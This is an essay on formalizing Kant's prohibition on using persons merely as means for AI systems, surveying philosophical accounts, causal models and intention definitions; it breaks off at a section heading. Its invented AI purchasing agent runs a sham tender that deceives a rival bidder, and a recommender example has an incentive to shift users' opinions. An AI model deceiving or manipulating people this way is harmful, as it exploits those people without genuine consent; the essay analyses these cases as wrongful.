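# Can a Prohibition on Using Other Agents Merely as Means Be Formalized for AI?

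## The prohibition and what it would take to formalize it

Immanuel Kant held that all moral duties rest on one supreme principle, the categorical imperative, which he formulated in several ways. One version, which philosophers call the humanity formula, appears in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). It requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in every other person, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". By "humanity" Kant meant the capacities that make someone a person, such as the ability to reason and to set and pursue one's own ends. People express much the same idea when they complain that someone was "just using" them.

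Most uses of other people are innocent, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* keeps "using" as a neutral word. In its examples, waiters use customers to earn tips, customers use waiters to get a meal, and a passenger uses a bus driver to cross town. To use someone, or treat them as a means, is to involve them in one's plan so that their presence or participation helps bring about one's end. Using someone *merely* as a means is wrongful, and accounts differ on why (lack of consent, an end the other cannot share, a bad attitude, a breached duty). The encyclopedia's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* compares a taxi driver with a horse. Both provide transport, but the driver chose his work and could consent to how a passenger who pays the agreed price treats him.

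Kant's example of using someone merely as a means is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but does not intend to. Kant wrote that the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him". An honest borrower needs the lender's money just as much, so need alone cannot make the false promise wrong.

The prohibition covers only part of morality. Kant thought a person could wrong someone by showing contempt for him without using him. An AI system that never treated anyone merely as a means could still behave badly by Kant's standards.

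### What "formalize" can mean

Formalizing the prohibition could mean defining the forbidden act, enabling a system to compute whether a plan falls under that definition, or making a system comply. Success at one does not ensure success at the others.

A definition has to be exact enough that two people who agree on the facts of a case must agree on whether it applies. Kant's vocabulary helps somewhat, because he described an end as the effect for which someone acts, and a means as what makes the action possible. Both are causal notions, so *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) expresses the prohibition in a causal model. It aims for an interpretation explicit enough to decide whether a specific action in a specific situation is permissible, which is a fair standard for any definition meant for a machine. It does not try to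 settle the correct reading of Kant.

Besides a definition, computing the answer requires a causal model and knowledge of the agent's goal. A hand-written model includes the goal, but in a trained system somebody has to find it. Under MacDermott and colleagues' definition of *goal-directedness*, a system pursues a goal to the extent that one can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it maximizes the corresponding utility function. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) starts from that definition and argues that what it means for an agent to have an intention is "up for negotiation". This is a problem for the prohibition because several utility functions may predict the same conduct equally well, and a plan might pass under one and fail under another.

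To comply with the prohibition, a system must be engineered so that the verdict governs what it does. On the Kantian view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compliance is not a matter of the machine's virtue, since AI systems have no moral duties and cannot bear responsibility. The duties stay with the people who design, deploy and use them. The same entry contains a reason to doubt the whole approach. The categorical imperative rarely applies directly to actions, and mostly supports narrower principles about lying, coercion, manipulation and the like. A designer could try to formalize those principles one at a time, but a general definition would still be useful for plans that none of them covers.

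### Causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that say how each depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the idea with a gas grill, which needs three equations:

- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high). The gas connection, the igniter and the presence of meat are each 0 or 1. These four inputs are set outside the model, and its equations determine everything else. For example, with the gas connected, the igniter pressed, the meat on and the knob at 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. A graph of the model has an arrow from each variable to those that depend directly on it, but doesn't show the equations. If the inputs are uncertain, a probability distribution over them gives probabilities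 for the other variables.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation. Suppose someone sets the flame to 1 regardless of the gas level, usually written do(flame = 1). This replaces the equation for the flame and leaves the other two unchanged, so the meat comes out rare. The gas level remains at 3 because changes pass only from causes to effects. A program can therefore calculate what would have happened if a variable had been different by replacing that variable's equation and solving again.

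A but-for cause is an event without which the effect would not have happened in the case at hand. In symbols, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if both are true and do(X = x′) makes Y differ from y for some other value x′. Lindner and Bentzen illustrate this with a reading lamp. The light goes on if someone presses the switch and the bulb is not broken, and a person can read if the light is on. Suppose someone presses the switch and reads. The press is a but-for cause of the reading because, if we intervene so that nobody presses the switch, the person no longer reads.

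The test fails when there is a backup. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, but Billy stood ready to throw if she had not. Her throw broke the window, yet the window would have broken without it. The logician Joseph Halpern addresses this by holding fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, then asking what would have happened without Suzy's throw. Refinements like this handle many cases, but none so far matches intuition in all of them. Lindner and Bentzen keep the simple test and acknowledge the gap. The gap matters for the prohibition because a swindler with a second victim in reserve would have got the money without the first, so the simple test would miss that he used the first as a means.

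An influence diagram is a causal model that also marks an agent's decisions and what it values. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, distinguish decision nodes, utility nodes and nodes for everything else. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. The decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule for choosing based on what it observes. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility.

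One example from Everitt and colleagues is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by shifting the user's opinions. The system therefore has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive on those opinions, meaning it could gain utility by controlling them. The test is whether expected utility changes when the posts alter the user's opinions but their direct effect on clicks is held fixed. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to utility. Whether the incentive is actually present depends on the equations. If the decision changes a variable that has no path to utility, that change is a side effect and the system has no such incentive on the variable.

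Influence diagrams are still used. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them for a quite different problem. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes how Koller and Milch extended them to games by giving each agent its own decision and utility nodes.

All of these tools depend on having the right model. Everitt and colleagues concede that the modeller must know the causal relationships, and that diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. The choice of variables also matters. A modeller who leaves out the recommender user's opinions gets a graph with a single arrow from posts to clicks, which shows no path through the user's mind. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* examines what makes a causal model apt.

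### Constraints and penalties

A constraint is a limit on which actions may be chosen. A penalty is a cost, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. An agent under a penalty picks the action with the highest value of

benefit − λ × harm,

where λ is a weight that the designer sets. An agent under a constraint first strikes out the forbidden actions and then picks the most beneficial of those that remain.

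The standard illustration is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor, against his will, for his organs. If the surgeon measures the benefit in lives saved and gives killing the visitor a weight of λ, he operates whenever the number of patients exceeds λ. With λ at 10, he refuses to kill for five patients but agrees to kill for eleven, and for any finite λ there is some number of patients for which he would kill. A constraint instead excludes the operation from his options, however many patients it would save. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, took over a slogan for this from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, "Rights trump utilities," which means that showing an action would maximize utility is not enough to justify infringing a right.

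Kant's prohibition is a constraint, and on his view it has no exceptions. He treats humanity primarily as an end in a negative sense, something not to be acted against. Self-preservation is a similar end, because people don't set out to produce it, but it keeps them from picking fights with dangerous people. A constraint differs most sharply from a penalty when one violation would prevent several others. A penalty that counts every killing by anyone favours killing one person to stop two murders, while a constraint on the agent's own acts still forbids that killing.

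A designer can choose what a rule measures separately from how strictly it binds. For example, the designer could forbid every plan that harms a bystander by more than a fixed amount, which is a constraint on harm, or deduct points for each person a plan uses, which is a penalty on use.

### The trolley cases

Much of the argument about using people runs through a few cases that Philippa Foot began and Thomson developed.

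In the side-track case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a bystander turns it onto another track, where it would kill one worker.

In the loop case, the other track curves back to the main line, so a trolley turned onto it would still reach the five if nothing stopped it. One heavy worker is on the loop, and his body would stop the trolley.

In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man. Pushing the man off would kill him and stop the trolley before it reached the five.

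Thomson reported that everyone she asked rejected the push. She thought the bystander may turn the trolley in both the side-track case and the loop, although the loop makes some people uneasy. (In 2008 she changed her mind about the side track.) She also tried out a test for using someone, which is whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one person had gone out of existence just before the agent acted. In the terms above, the disappearance is an intervention that sets the person's presence to zero. The bystander at the side track could still have saved the five, but the surgeon and the bystander at the loop could not. Since Thomson would allow the turn at the loop and forbid the surgery, she concluded that using someone cannot explain the difference between permissible and impermissible killings.

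Others explain the side track and footbridge cases by the doctrine of double effect, which says that a harm one may not intend, as an end or a means, may sometimes be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a sufficient good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* doubts that judgments about such bare, artificial situations are reliable precedents for programming autonomous vehicles. That is a good reason not to copy the verdicts into a machine, but the cases can still show what a proposed definition implies, because they change one causal feature at a time.

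### A purchasing agent and three plans

The following invented case involves money instead of lives, which is closer to what AI systems do. A company's AI purchasing agent is trying to get a discount from a supplier that would be worth 10 to the agent. Bea runs a small firm that buys from the same supplier and also sells competing goods. The agent can get the discount in two ways, each of which costs it 1.

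With the *bulk order*, the agent orders so much at once that the supplier grants the discount. The order ties up the supplier's trucks, so Bea's delivery comes late, and the delay costs her 3.

In the *sham tender*, the agent asks Bea for a bid that it will never accept. It shows her bid to the supplier, who lowers the price to keep the business. Preparing the bid costs Bea 3.

In both plans the agent nets 9 and Bea loses 3, for a joint gain of 6, and in both the agent foresees her loss. The causal graphs differ:

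```
Bulk order

    discount  <--  bulk order  -->  Bea's delivery is late  -->  Bea loses 3


Sham tender

    request  -->  Bea prepares a bid  -->  pressure on supplier  -->  discount
                          |
                          v
                     Bea loses 3
```

The bulk order is a common cause of the discount and the delay. If we intervene to make Bea's delivery arrive on time, say because another haulier has a truck free, the agent still gets its discount. In the sham tender, Bea's bid is a link in the causal chain that leads to the discount. If she declines to bid, the agent has nothing to show the supplier and gets no discount. Her *loss*, however, is on a side branch in both graphs, so refunding her the 3 would not affect the discount in either case.

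In the third plan, the *honest tender*, the agent asks Bea for a bid and may show it to the supplier, as in the sham, but it will buy from her if her offer is better. Her bid is still on the path to the discount, and the graph gains an arrow from her bid to a contract that she has a real chance of winning.

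## Using a person, and using a person merely as a means

The purchasing agent needs Bea's bid in both the sham tender and the honest tender, so in ordinary language it uses her both times. It does not use her in the bulk order, although she loses 3 there as well. A definition of use has to distinguish the tenders from the bulk order, and an account of "merely" has to distinguish the sham tender from the honest one. The philosopher Samuel Kerstein surveys attempts at both for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and reports objections to nearly all of them.

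### What counts as using someone

Benefiting from someone is not enough to count as using them. A runner may enjoy the singing of a stranger she passes on her usual route, but she does not use him. Acting in response to someone is not enough either, since a man who frowns at a woman coming towards him may only be showing that she is unwelcome.

In 2009 Kerstein suggested that an agent uses another person when it intentionally does something to that person in order to secure one of its ends. Under this definition a wife who lies to her husband to keep his birthday party a surprise uses him. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers, foreseeing that bystanders will die, does not use the bystanders as long as he does not intentionally do anything to them. (That does not make the bombing permissible.)

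The definition runs into trouble with an usher at a concert. A small child is about to fall through the railing of a balcony, and the usher pushes a spectator aside to reach her. The usher has intentionally done something to the spectator for the sake of an end, so by the 2009 definition she has used him. But he contributed nothing to the rescue and was simply in the way. T. M. Scanlon (2008) and Alexander Guerrero (2016) therefore add a requirement about what the other person is meant to contribute, and Kerstein's own definition of 2013 includes it. An agent uses another if and only if

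1. the agent intentionally does something to or with the other in order to realize an end, and
2. the agent intends the other's presence or participation to contribute to realizing it.

The usher meets the first condition but not the second.

An agent can use a person's reason, emotions or body. A tourist who asks the way uses someone's knowledge, and a politician may use voters' fear of crime to win support for more police spending. Kerstein leaves open whether people who use someone's cells, or data about their social media activity, also use that person. If they do, the prohibition would cover biobanks and technology companies.

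The 2013 definition also implies that a doctor who treats a patient to save his life is using him, which Derek Parfit found implausible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, Paulus Kaufmann avoids this implication by saying that an agent does not use someone if its ultimate aim is to bring about some state in that person, good or bad. Kaufmann's rule also implies that a sadist whose ultimate aim is his victim's pain does not use the victim, which is tolerable because cruelty can be wrong without being a kind of use.

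In *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020), Pauline Kleingeld defines an agent as using someone if, in the agent's own reasoning behind the action, that person serves to realize or promote the agent's ends. In her example, a woman at a music festival sits down in the dark on what she thinks is a large bag but is actually a man who has drunk himself into a coma. The woman does not use him on Kleingeld's definition, because in her own reasoning she is using a bag, even though an onlooker might say that she is using him as a seat.

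If a designer applied this unchanged to software, a system whose model had variables for bids and accounts but none for people would never count as using anybody. Someone would have to specify which variables stand for persons or for what they do and own. Melissa Fahmy raised a similar difficulty about human beings, since a thief need not think about the owner of what he steals. Kleingeld replied in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024) that a thief who takes someone's bag for his own purposes uses its owner, just as he would if he took the owner's kidney. The reply is reasonable, but it means a program could not classify theft as use without information about who owns what.

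### Tools and obstacles

A bus driver serves a passenger's purposes, while the spectator gets in the way of the usher's. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) drew a similar distinction while defending the doctrine of double effect. He called harmful agency "direct" when people are harmed at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something that serves the agent's purpose. He then divided direct agency into plans that exploit a victim's presence and plans that remove an obstacle the victim presents. He objected to direct agency because it presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. This objection fits exploiting a person better than removing an obstacle, since the usher would have been glad if the spectator had stayed at home.

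It is not always easy to tell using a person from removing an obstacle. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) describes a case in which Jack wants to ask Mary for a date when she comes to the library. Jack would feel awkward asking in front of Sam, who is sitting there, so he invents a story about music at a coffeehouse. Sam sets off, and a drunk driver kills him on the way. Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's definition of direct agency covers too much, since Jack meets it without aiming at anything worse than a small deception. The case is also hard to classify under the definition of use. Jack wants Sam gone, which makes Sam an obstacle, but he also relies on Sam's liking for the coffeehouse and on his driving there, so in a sense Sam's participation contributes to the plan.

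Thomson's disappearance test helps distinguish using a person from dealing with an obstacle. If Sam had disappeared just before Jack spoke to him, Jack could still have asked Mary for the date, so Sam was an obstacle. If the bus driver had disappeared, the passenger would have been stranded, so the passenger was using the driver. The test doesn't help when the end concerns the person himself. Without the patient, the doctor would have nobody to save, whether or not the doctor was using him.

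Any program that looks for use in a causal graph has to make this distinction. Suppose Bea has booked the supplier's last free truck, and the purchasing agent gets her booking cancelled so that it can place its bulk order. The cancellation is on a directed path from the agent's decision to the discount, just as Bea's bid is in the sham tender. A program that looked only for such paths would conclude that the agent uses Bea in both plans. To tell them apart, it must also compute what would have happened if Bea had not existed. In the truck case, the agent would have got its discount without cancelling anything, because a truck would have been free. In the sham tender, it would have had no bid from her to show the supplier.

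### An end the other cannot share

Kant wrote that the deceived lender cannot "contain the end" of the false promise. Many readers take this to mean that an agent uses someone merely as a means if that person cannot share the agent's end in using them. Two people share an end when both are trying to realize it, or have chosen to try. The relevant end is the borrower's immediate one, which is to get the money and never repay it. His ultimate end might be one the lender could share, such as curing cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways of understanding "cannot".

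On Thomas Hill's logical reading, a person is used merely as a means when it is logically impossible for them to share the user's end. A lender, for example, cannot share a borrower's aim of never repaying, because someone who hands over money without expecting it back is giving it away. One might object that a lender could expect repayment and still hope for a default, because a default would ruin the borrower's reputation. Lina Papadaki answers that this would not be a loan, since lending involves wanting the money back. Mugging is a bigger problem for the reading. Suppose a man threatens a passerby with a gun and gets $100. It is very unlikely, but logically possible, that the passerby was hoping to give this same man $100 and failed to recognize him. The passerby could then share the mugger's end, so the definition would not cover a plain case of using someone merely as a means.

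On Christine Korsgaard's reading, a person cannot share an agent's end if the agent's behaviour prevents them from choosing whether to contribute to it. The false promise prevents this choice by hiding what the borrower is after. But suppose some young men out hiking run out of water and are unsure of the way down. They see a hiker who had parked near them and follow him, staying out of sight because they are too embarrassed to tell him. They have used his knowledge of the terrain and kept him from choosing whether to help, yet it is hard to see what they have done wrong. Papadaki would add that the person must have a *right* to make the choice. That probably clears the young men, but it means we must settle what rights people have before we can apply the account.

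A third reading appeals to practical rationality. Kant thought that anyone who wills an end must also will the necessary means within their power, or else give up the end. It is therefore irrational to pursue an end while willing something that would defeat it. On this reading, a person cannot share an agent's end if pursuing it would defeat an end of their own that they would be unwilling to give up even if they knew the likely effects. A healthy patient who wants to attend his daughter's wedding cannot share a surgeon's end of removing his heart and lungs.

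This version might appeal most to an engineer because it only requires checking whether the agent's end is consistent with a list of the other person's ends, but it rules out fair competition. If two players each want to be the sole top player of the year, each uses the other by trying to defeat them, and neither can share the other's end. The account therefore implies that each uses the other merely as a means, even if both obey every rule.

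### Possible consent

Kant remarked that the lender could not agree to the borrower's behaviour. Onora O'Neill developed this remark into an account on which an agent uses someone merely as a means if that person cannot consent to the use. In her sense, people can consent only if they could avert the use by withholding their agreement. If a customer authorizes an expensive repair because the repairer lied about what is wrong with his refrigerator, he cannot refuse what she is really doing because he does not know about it. A mugger's victim knows what is happening but cannot avert it by refusing, because the mugger will take the money anyway.

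A programmer could easily make the mistake of checking only whether Bea's refusal would stop the plan. That check would permit the sham tender, because Bea could stop it by declining to bid. But she would be refusing to compete for a contract, which is what she thinks the agent is offering. She has no chance to refuse a sham she does not know about, so the check has to take account of her beliefs.

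The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out a problem with O'Neill's wording. She writes at one point that people can dissent if they can "avert or modify" the action. But a victim who persuades a mugger to take only half the money has modified the action, and nobody would say the victim was free to dissent from it.

The standard counterexample is a jogger who collapses in a park. She is unconscious and cannot consent to CPR, yet the passerby who gives it does nothing wrong. To avoid this, one could say that an agent uses someone merely as a means only if the agent itself made that person unable to consent. The amended account is too narrow because it excludes a man who assaults a drugged woman but had no part in drugging her. It also seems too broad. Suppose you lie to your sister-in-law about where you will be one afternoon because she could not keep your wife's surprise party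 a secret. You have used her to keep your wife from becoming suspicious, and your lie made her unable to consent. Some people think you used her merely as a means, but many do not.

In a similar case from Parfit with higher stakes, you lie to a witness so that she will repeat the lie to a criminal who would otherwise kill her. You know that if you told her the truth, she would lie badly. Here too, the deception does not seem to use her merely as a means.

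The sister-in-law and the witness could each share your end, since neither has a purpose that it would defeat. This suggests combining the two tests, so that an agent uses someone merely as a means when it both makes them unable to consent and pursues an end that they cannot rationally share. The combined test still condemns the false promise and the mugging, but not the surprise party, the hikers or the fair competitors. It fails to condemn the second man in the drugging case. It also condemns a mugging victim who escapes by pushing one of two attackers into the other, which hardly anyone thinks wrong. An exception for people defending themselves or others against being used would fix that, but it would make the rule longer.

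On some accounts, the test is whether people can consent to the agent's *maxim*, the general principle it acts on, rather than to the particular use. Kleingeld objects that this test also covers cases in which nobody is used. A drowning man cannot consent to a bystander's maxim of never helping anyone, but a bystander who walks past is not using him.

### Actual consent

Nozick and Scanlon suggest a more direct test: an agent uses someone merely as a means if that person has not actually consented. Kleingeld thinks this excuses some agents too easily. She imagines a genocidal dictator who selects members of the targeted group for dangerous medical experiments. One of them, a radical utilitarian, consents because he believes the results will benefit humanity. The dictator neither knows nor cares. If only the victims' consent matters, she uses all of them except him merely as means, which is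 odd because she treats them all in the same way for the same reason.

Kleingeld therefore focuses on the agent, who she says uses someone merely as a means if and only if the agent uses them for its own ends without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their genuine actual consent to being used in that way for that end. For consent to be genuine, the person must be competent and must understand what end they would serve, how, and what it would require of them. Consent obtained through deceit or manipulation is not genuine. Kleingeld includes "as a matter of moral principle" to cover cases like a dictator who experiments only on people who consent, because it amuses her to do so. She still uses them merely as means, because if her taste changed, she would choose the people who protested most loudly.

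Informed consent in medical research already works roughly like this. Researchers fulfill their duty by following procedures that exclude anyone who has not consented, and it is not enough that the subjects happen to agree. A designer could check software in a similar way by testing whether the system would have stopped if the person had refused. The clause about principle is much harder to check. A system that asks for consent because its training rewarded asking may be no better, by Kleingeld's standard, than the dictator who asks because it amuses her. For many purposes, a designer might accept a system that reliably stops when someone refuses, and leave acting on principle to the people who built it.

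Unconscious patients are the obvious difficulty for an actual-consent account. Kerstein describes one who arrives in an emergency room with severe injuries. Only an experimental treatment could save his life, so the doctor enrols him in a study of it. Because he has not consented, the account seems to imply that she uses him merely as a means. Kleingeld originally answered the jogger case by arguing that a rescuer who wants to save the jogger's life is not using her, because the CPR is the means and the jogger's survival is the end. That answer depends on Kleingeld's definition of use, and anyone who thinks that doctors use the patients they treat will reject it. In 2024 Kleingeld added that rescuers may presume consent unless they find evidence against it, such as a living will, and she said the same of the emergency patient.

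Paul Formosa would add exceptions to the rule for people who are not competent to consent, people whom reason requires to consent, and people whom reason forbids to consent. None of these exceptions covers an example from G. A. Cohen, in which someone positions herself so that another person blocks the light from her eyes. She uses him as a shade without asking, but it seems absurd to say that she wrongs him.

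An agent can also be mistaken about consent. In one of Kleingeld's examples, a careful researcher asks all her subjects for consent, but one subject's identical twin gives it in the subject's place. Kleingeld holds that the researcher has not used the subject merely as a means, because she made consent a condition and was deceived about whether she had it. If an agent is to blame for its false belief, for example because it pressured someone into saying yes or ignored their "no", it may still be using them merely as a means. An auditor applying this to a machine would need a record of what the machine had reason to believe and a standard for how carefully it should have checked for consent.

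Kleingeld's account concerns an agent's reasoning, so she has to explain how it applies to outward conduct. She imagines a man who roams the parks looking for people to resuscitate so that he can become famous. When he gives a jogger CPR, he uses the jogger merely as a means, but the action is still permissible and only his reasoning is wrong. Other actions, such as taking organs from an unsuspecting healthy person, cannot be performed without using someone merely as a means, and these are prohibited whatever the agent's reasons. A checker could forbid such actions by name without any information about a system's goals, which would be a modest gain.

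### Reasons to consent

Parfit asks whether people could rationally consent, rather than whether they did or could consent. On the account he discusses, an agent does not use someone merely as a means if that person has sufficient reasons to agree to being treated that way. These reasons come from the facts of the situation and need not match what the person wants. Some are partial, such as our reasons to look after ourselves and our families, and others are impartial, such as anyone's reason to prevent a stranger's pain. Parfit thinks that when the two kinds conflict, we often have sufficient reasons to act on either.

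In his version of the footbridge case, a bystander can open a trapdoor by remote control, dropping a man in front of a train. The impact will kill the man but trigger the brakes, saving five other people. He has good reason to refuse, but saving the five may also give him sufficient reason to agree. If so, this account surprisingly implies that the bystander does not use him merely as a means. The same reasoning may apply to the surgeon who kills one healthy patient for his organs, even if the patient is begging for his life. Kleingeld replies that Kant never permits killing or stealing on the ground that the victim could rationally have agreed.

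*The Prohibition of instrumentalization* rejects both Kant's and Parfit's accounts in favour of the view that an agent uses someone merely as a means if that person has no reason to consent to how the agent uses them. Taken strictly, this view would not condemn a use that the person had even a slight reason to accept, so it would protect the man on the trapdoor no better.

### Attitudes

Parfit also gives a more literal definition, on which we use someone merely as a means if we use them and also regard them as a mere tool. To regard someone this way is to ignore their well-being and moral claims and be ready to treat them in whatever way would best achieve our aims. A kidnapper who would do anything to his victim for profit fits this definition. So does a gangster who regards the barista selling him coffee as a mere tool and would hurt her if that served his interests, even though he does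 nothing wrong when he just pays for his coffee.

Robert Audi's version requires that someone act toward a person from purely instrumental motives, not care about any other aspect of the action, and be disposed not to start caring. It seems to give the same verdict on the gangster. Both definitions also fail to cover Kant's own example of the false promise if the borrower has a few scruples. A borrower who promises falsely, but who would not murder the lender's family and would not lie if the loss would bankrupt the lender, does not regard him as a mere tool. Parfit can handle this borrower with a stronger principle that also forbids *coming close* to using someone merely as a means by giving too little weight to their interests, but that principle needs a standard for how much weight is enough.

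A purchasing program whose utility function includes only money resembles the gangster. If it has attitudes at all, it has the same one towards every supplier and customer, so a test based on attitudes would rule out its honest tenders as well as its sham ones. Such a test might help a buyer decide which program to trust, but it would not help the program choose between plans.

### Duties owed to the person

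On Fahmy's (2023) account, an agent uses someone merely as a means if and only if it uses them and the use violates a duty it owes them. This gives the right result for the jogger, the hikers, the fair competitors and the human sunshade, provided that the agents in those cases breach no duty they owe. Fahmy includes duties that consent cannot lift, so on her account an agent can use even a willing person merely as a means.

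Critics usually object that this account is only as clear as the duties it relies on. Also, if a machine already had a full list of duties and rejected any plan that broke one, the definition of use would not change which plans it rejected. It would only separate the rejected plans that wrongly used someone from those that were wrong in other ways. That may be useful in an audit, but most of the work of formalizing the prohibition would be in writing the list.

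Japa Pallikkathayil goes further and drops the requirement that the person be used. On her reconstruction of Kant, one treats someone merely as a means by violating their rights or by expressing a denial of their equal standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a criminal who shoves someone out of his way while escaping would then be treating them merely as a means, even though they are only an obstacle to him.

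### When consent is not enough

The accounts based on consent also have trouble with people who agree to terrible terms. In an example from Nancy Davis, a mother cannot afford a good education for her children, and a rich man offers to pay for excellent schools if she will be his personal slave. She understands the offer, and he does not threaten to make her worse off than she would have been without him, so on one common view of coercion he does not coerce her. She could also prevent the arrangement by refusing. The arrangement therefore passes the tests of both actual and possible consent, yet many people would say he is using her merely as a means.

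Claudia Blöser raised a similar objection to Kleingeld, using the examples of a seller who charges thirsty people exorbitant prices for water and workers who agree to work in a sweatshop. Kleingeld replied that desperate circumstances force these people to agree, so their consent is not genuine, though she conceded that there is room for debate. Her reply gives the right verdict in clear cases, but it depends heavily on what counts as "genuine" consent. A program would need a standard for how desperate a person must be, and how unfair the price, before consent stops being genuine, and nobody can derive that standard from a record of who agreed to what.

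Another case separates using someone merely as a means from harming them. An elderly salesman believes that his company is hiding its latest sales leads from him to push him into retirement. He threatens to tell everyone that the office manager is a lesbian unless she gets him the leads. Almost everyone already knows, and company policy is to give the leads to any salesperson who asks, so she takes the threat for an ill-advised joke and hands them over. She understood what he wanted and agreed voluntarily, and she lost nothing. Some philosophers believe he nevertheless acted wrongly, in which case he wronged her without harming her. Others, such as Scanlon, would say he only revealed a bad attitude.

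Kerstein uses the salesman example to distinguish patient-focused accounts, which concern the person being used, from agent-focused accounts, which concern what the agent could reasonably believe. The manager did consent, but the salesman could not reasonably have believed that her consent was voluntary. A system choosing a plan can rely only on what it has reason to believe at the time, so it needs an agent-focused rule. An investigator reviewing a complaint afterwards can find out whether the person really agreed.

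Bea could also be wronged without losing anything. Suppose the purchasing agent paid her 3 for preparing her bid but did not tell her that the tender was a sham. She would be no worse off, but she would still have spent her time on a competition that did not exist.

### The sham tender and what a machine would need to know

In the bulk order, the agent does not use Bea, so it cannot be using her merely as a means, though delaying her delivery may be wrong for other reasons. Most of the accounts condemn the sham tender, as one would hope. Parfit's test of rational consent may not, because the plan produces a joint gain of 6, which gives Bea at least some impartial reason to accept her loss. A test of attitude would condemn the sham only if the agent were prepared to treat Bea in any way that was profitable, so an agent with a built-in limit on the loss it may impose on a bidder would pass.

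Even the honest tender may use Bea merely as a means. Bea wants the contract, but the agent hopes her bid will lead its supplier to lower its price, in which case she won't get it. She cannot rationally share that end, so on the rationality reading the honest tender is wrong for the same reason that fair competition is. On the consent accounts, whether the tender is acceptable depends largely on whether Bea knows that the agent may show her bid to the supplier. If the agent keeps this from her, she agrees to compete but not to be used as leverage. The agent could fix this by adding a sentence to its request for bids saying that it may share them with its supplier.

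The table lists what a program would have to represent to apply each account, besides the plan itself and Bea's part in it.

| What makes the use wrongful | What a machine must represent | Does the sham tender use Bea merely as a means? |
|---|---|---|
| She cannot logically share the agent's end | The agent's immediate end, and what bidding involves by definition | Yes, if bidding by definition means hoping to win |
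| The agent keeps her from choosing whether to contribute | What she knows and which choices she has (in Papadaki's version, also her rights) | Yes |
| She cannot rationally share the agent's end | Her ends, and which of them she would give up | Yes, if she is unwilling to waste 3 |
| She cannot consent | What she knows, and whether an informed refusal would stop the plan | Yes |
| She has not consented | What she agreed to, and whether her agreement was genuine | Yes, since she agreed only to compete |
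| The agent does not make the use conditional on her consent (Kleingeld) | The agent's own principles, and what it has reason to believe about her consent | Yes, even if she sees through the sham and bids anyway |
| She lacks sufficient reason to consent | All the reasons for and against, including benefits to others | Perhaps not |
| The agent regards her as a mere tool | The agent's motives and dispositions | Only if it would do anything to her that paid |
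| The use breaches a duty owed to her | Her rights and the agent's duties | Yes, if the agent owes bidders honesty |

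## Telling what an agent intends from what it only foresees

On Kerstein's definition, using someone requires intending them to contribute to one's end. A causal graph alone cannot show whether an agent intends this. Suppose another company asks Bea for a bid because it really hopes to buy from her. The company's supplier hears about the request and cuts its price to keep the business. The request leads to a bid and the bid to a discount, just as in the sham tender, but this company did not use Bea to put pressure on its supplier, because it did not ask for her bid in order to get a discount.

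To tell the two companies apart, a program has to identify which effects each one acted to bring about. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions of intention that a program could compute. Under all of them, an agent intends an effect if it is part of the agent's reason for choosing the action. To test for this, one changes the model and checks whether the agent would still choose the same action.

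*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) uses the legal distinction between *direct* intent, which covers an agent's goal and its means of reaching it, and *oblique* intent, which covers side effects that the agent is almost certain will follow. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt an official, because the bribe was his means. A dental patient intends the pain only obliquely, because it is a side effect of the treatment. Kant's prohibition is about means, so it needs a definition of direct intent.

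### Removing an outcome from the model

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, use an influence diagram to find the policy with the highest expected utility. They then find the outcome with the highest value of utility × probability under that policy, which they call the best foreseen outcome. It covers everything the agent can optimistically expect to happen, including side effects. To identify what the agent intends, they remove nodes from the diagram and solve it again. An intention is a smallest set of nodes, with their foreseen values, whose removal changes the best policy.

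In the side-track case, the bystander gains 5 from saving the five workers, loses 1 from the death of the one worker, and loses a small amount from throwing the switch. If we remove the nodes for the one worker, the bystander still throws the switch, so his death is a side effect. If we remove the nodes for the five, the bystander has nothing to gain and does not throw the switch, so the bystander intends to save them.

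The method evaluates whole plans, which matters in a case Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the side-side track. One person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but an empty third track branches off before the trolley would reach the five. Turning the trolley towards the five makes sense only if the agent also intends to throw a second switch, sending it onto the empty track. Solving the diagram yields a single policy that includes both throws.

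Removing a node leaves it unclear what should happen to the nodes that depend on it. If we delete Bea's bid, for example, we don't know whether the supplier should respond as if she had bid or as if she had not. Later definitions avoid this problem by fixing the variable at a value instead.

### Affecting a variable and bringing about an outcome

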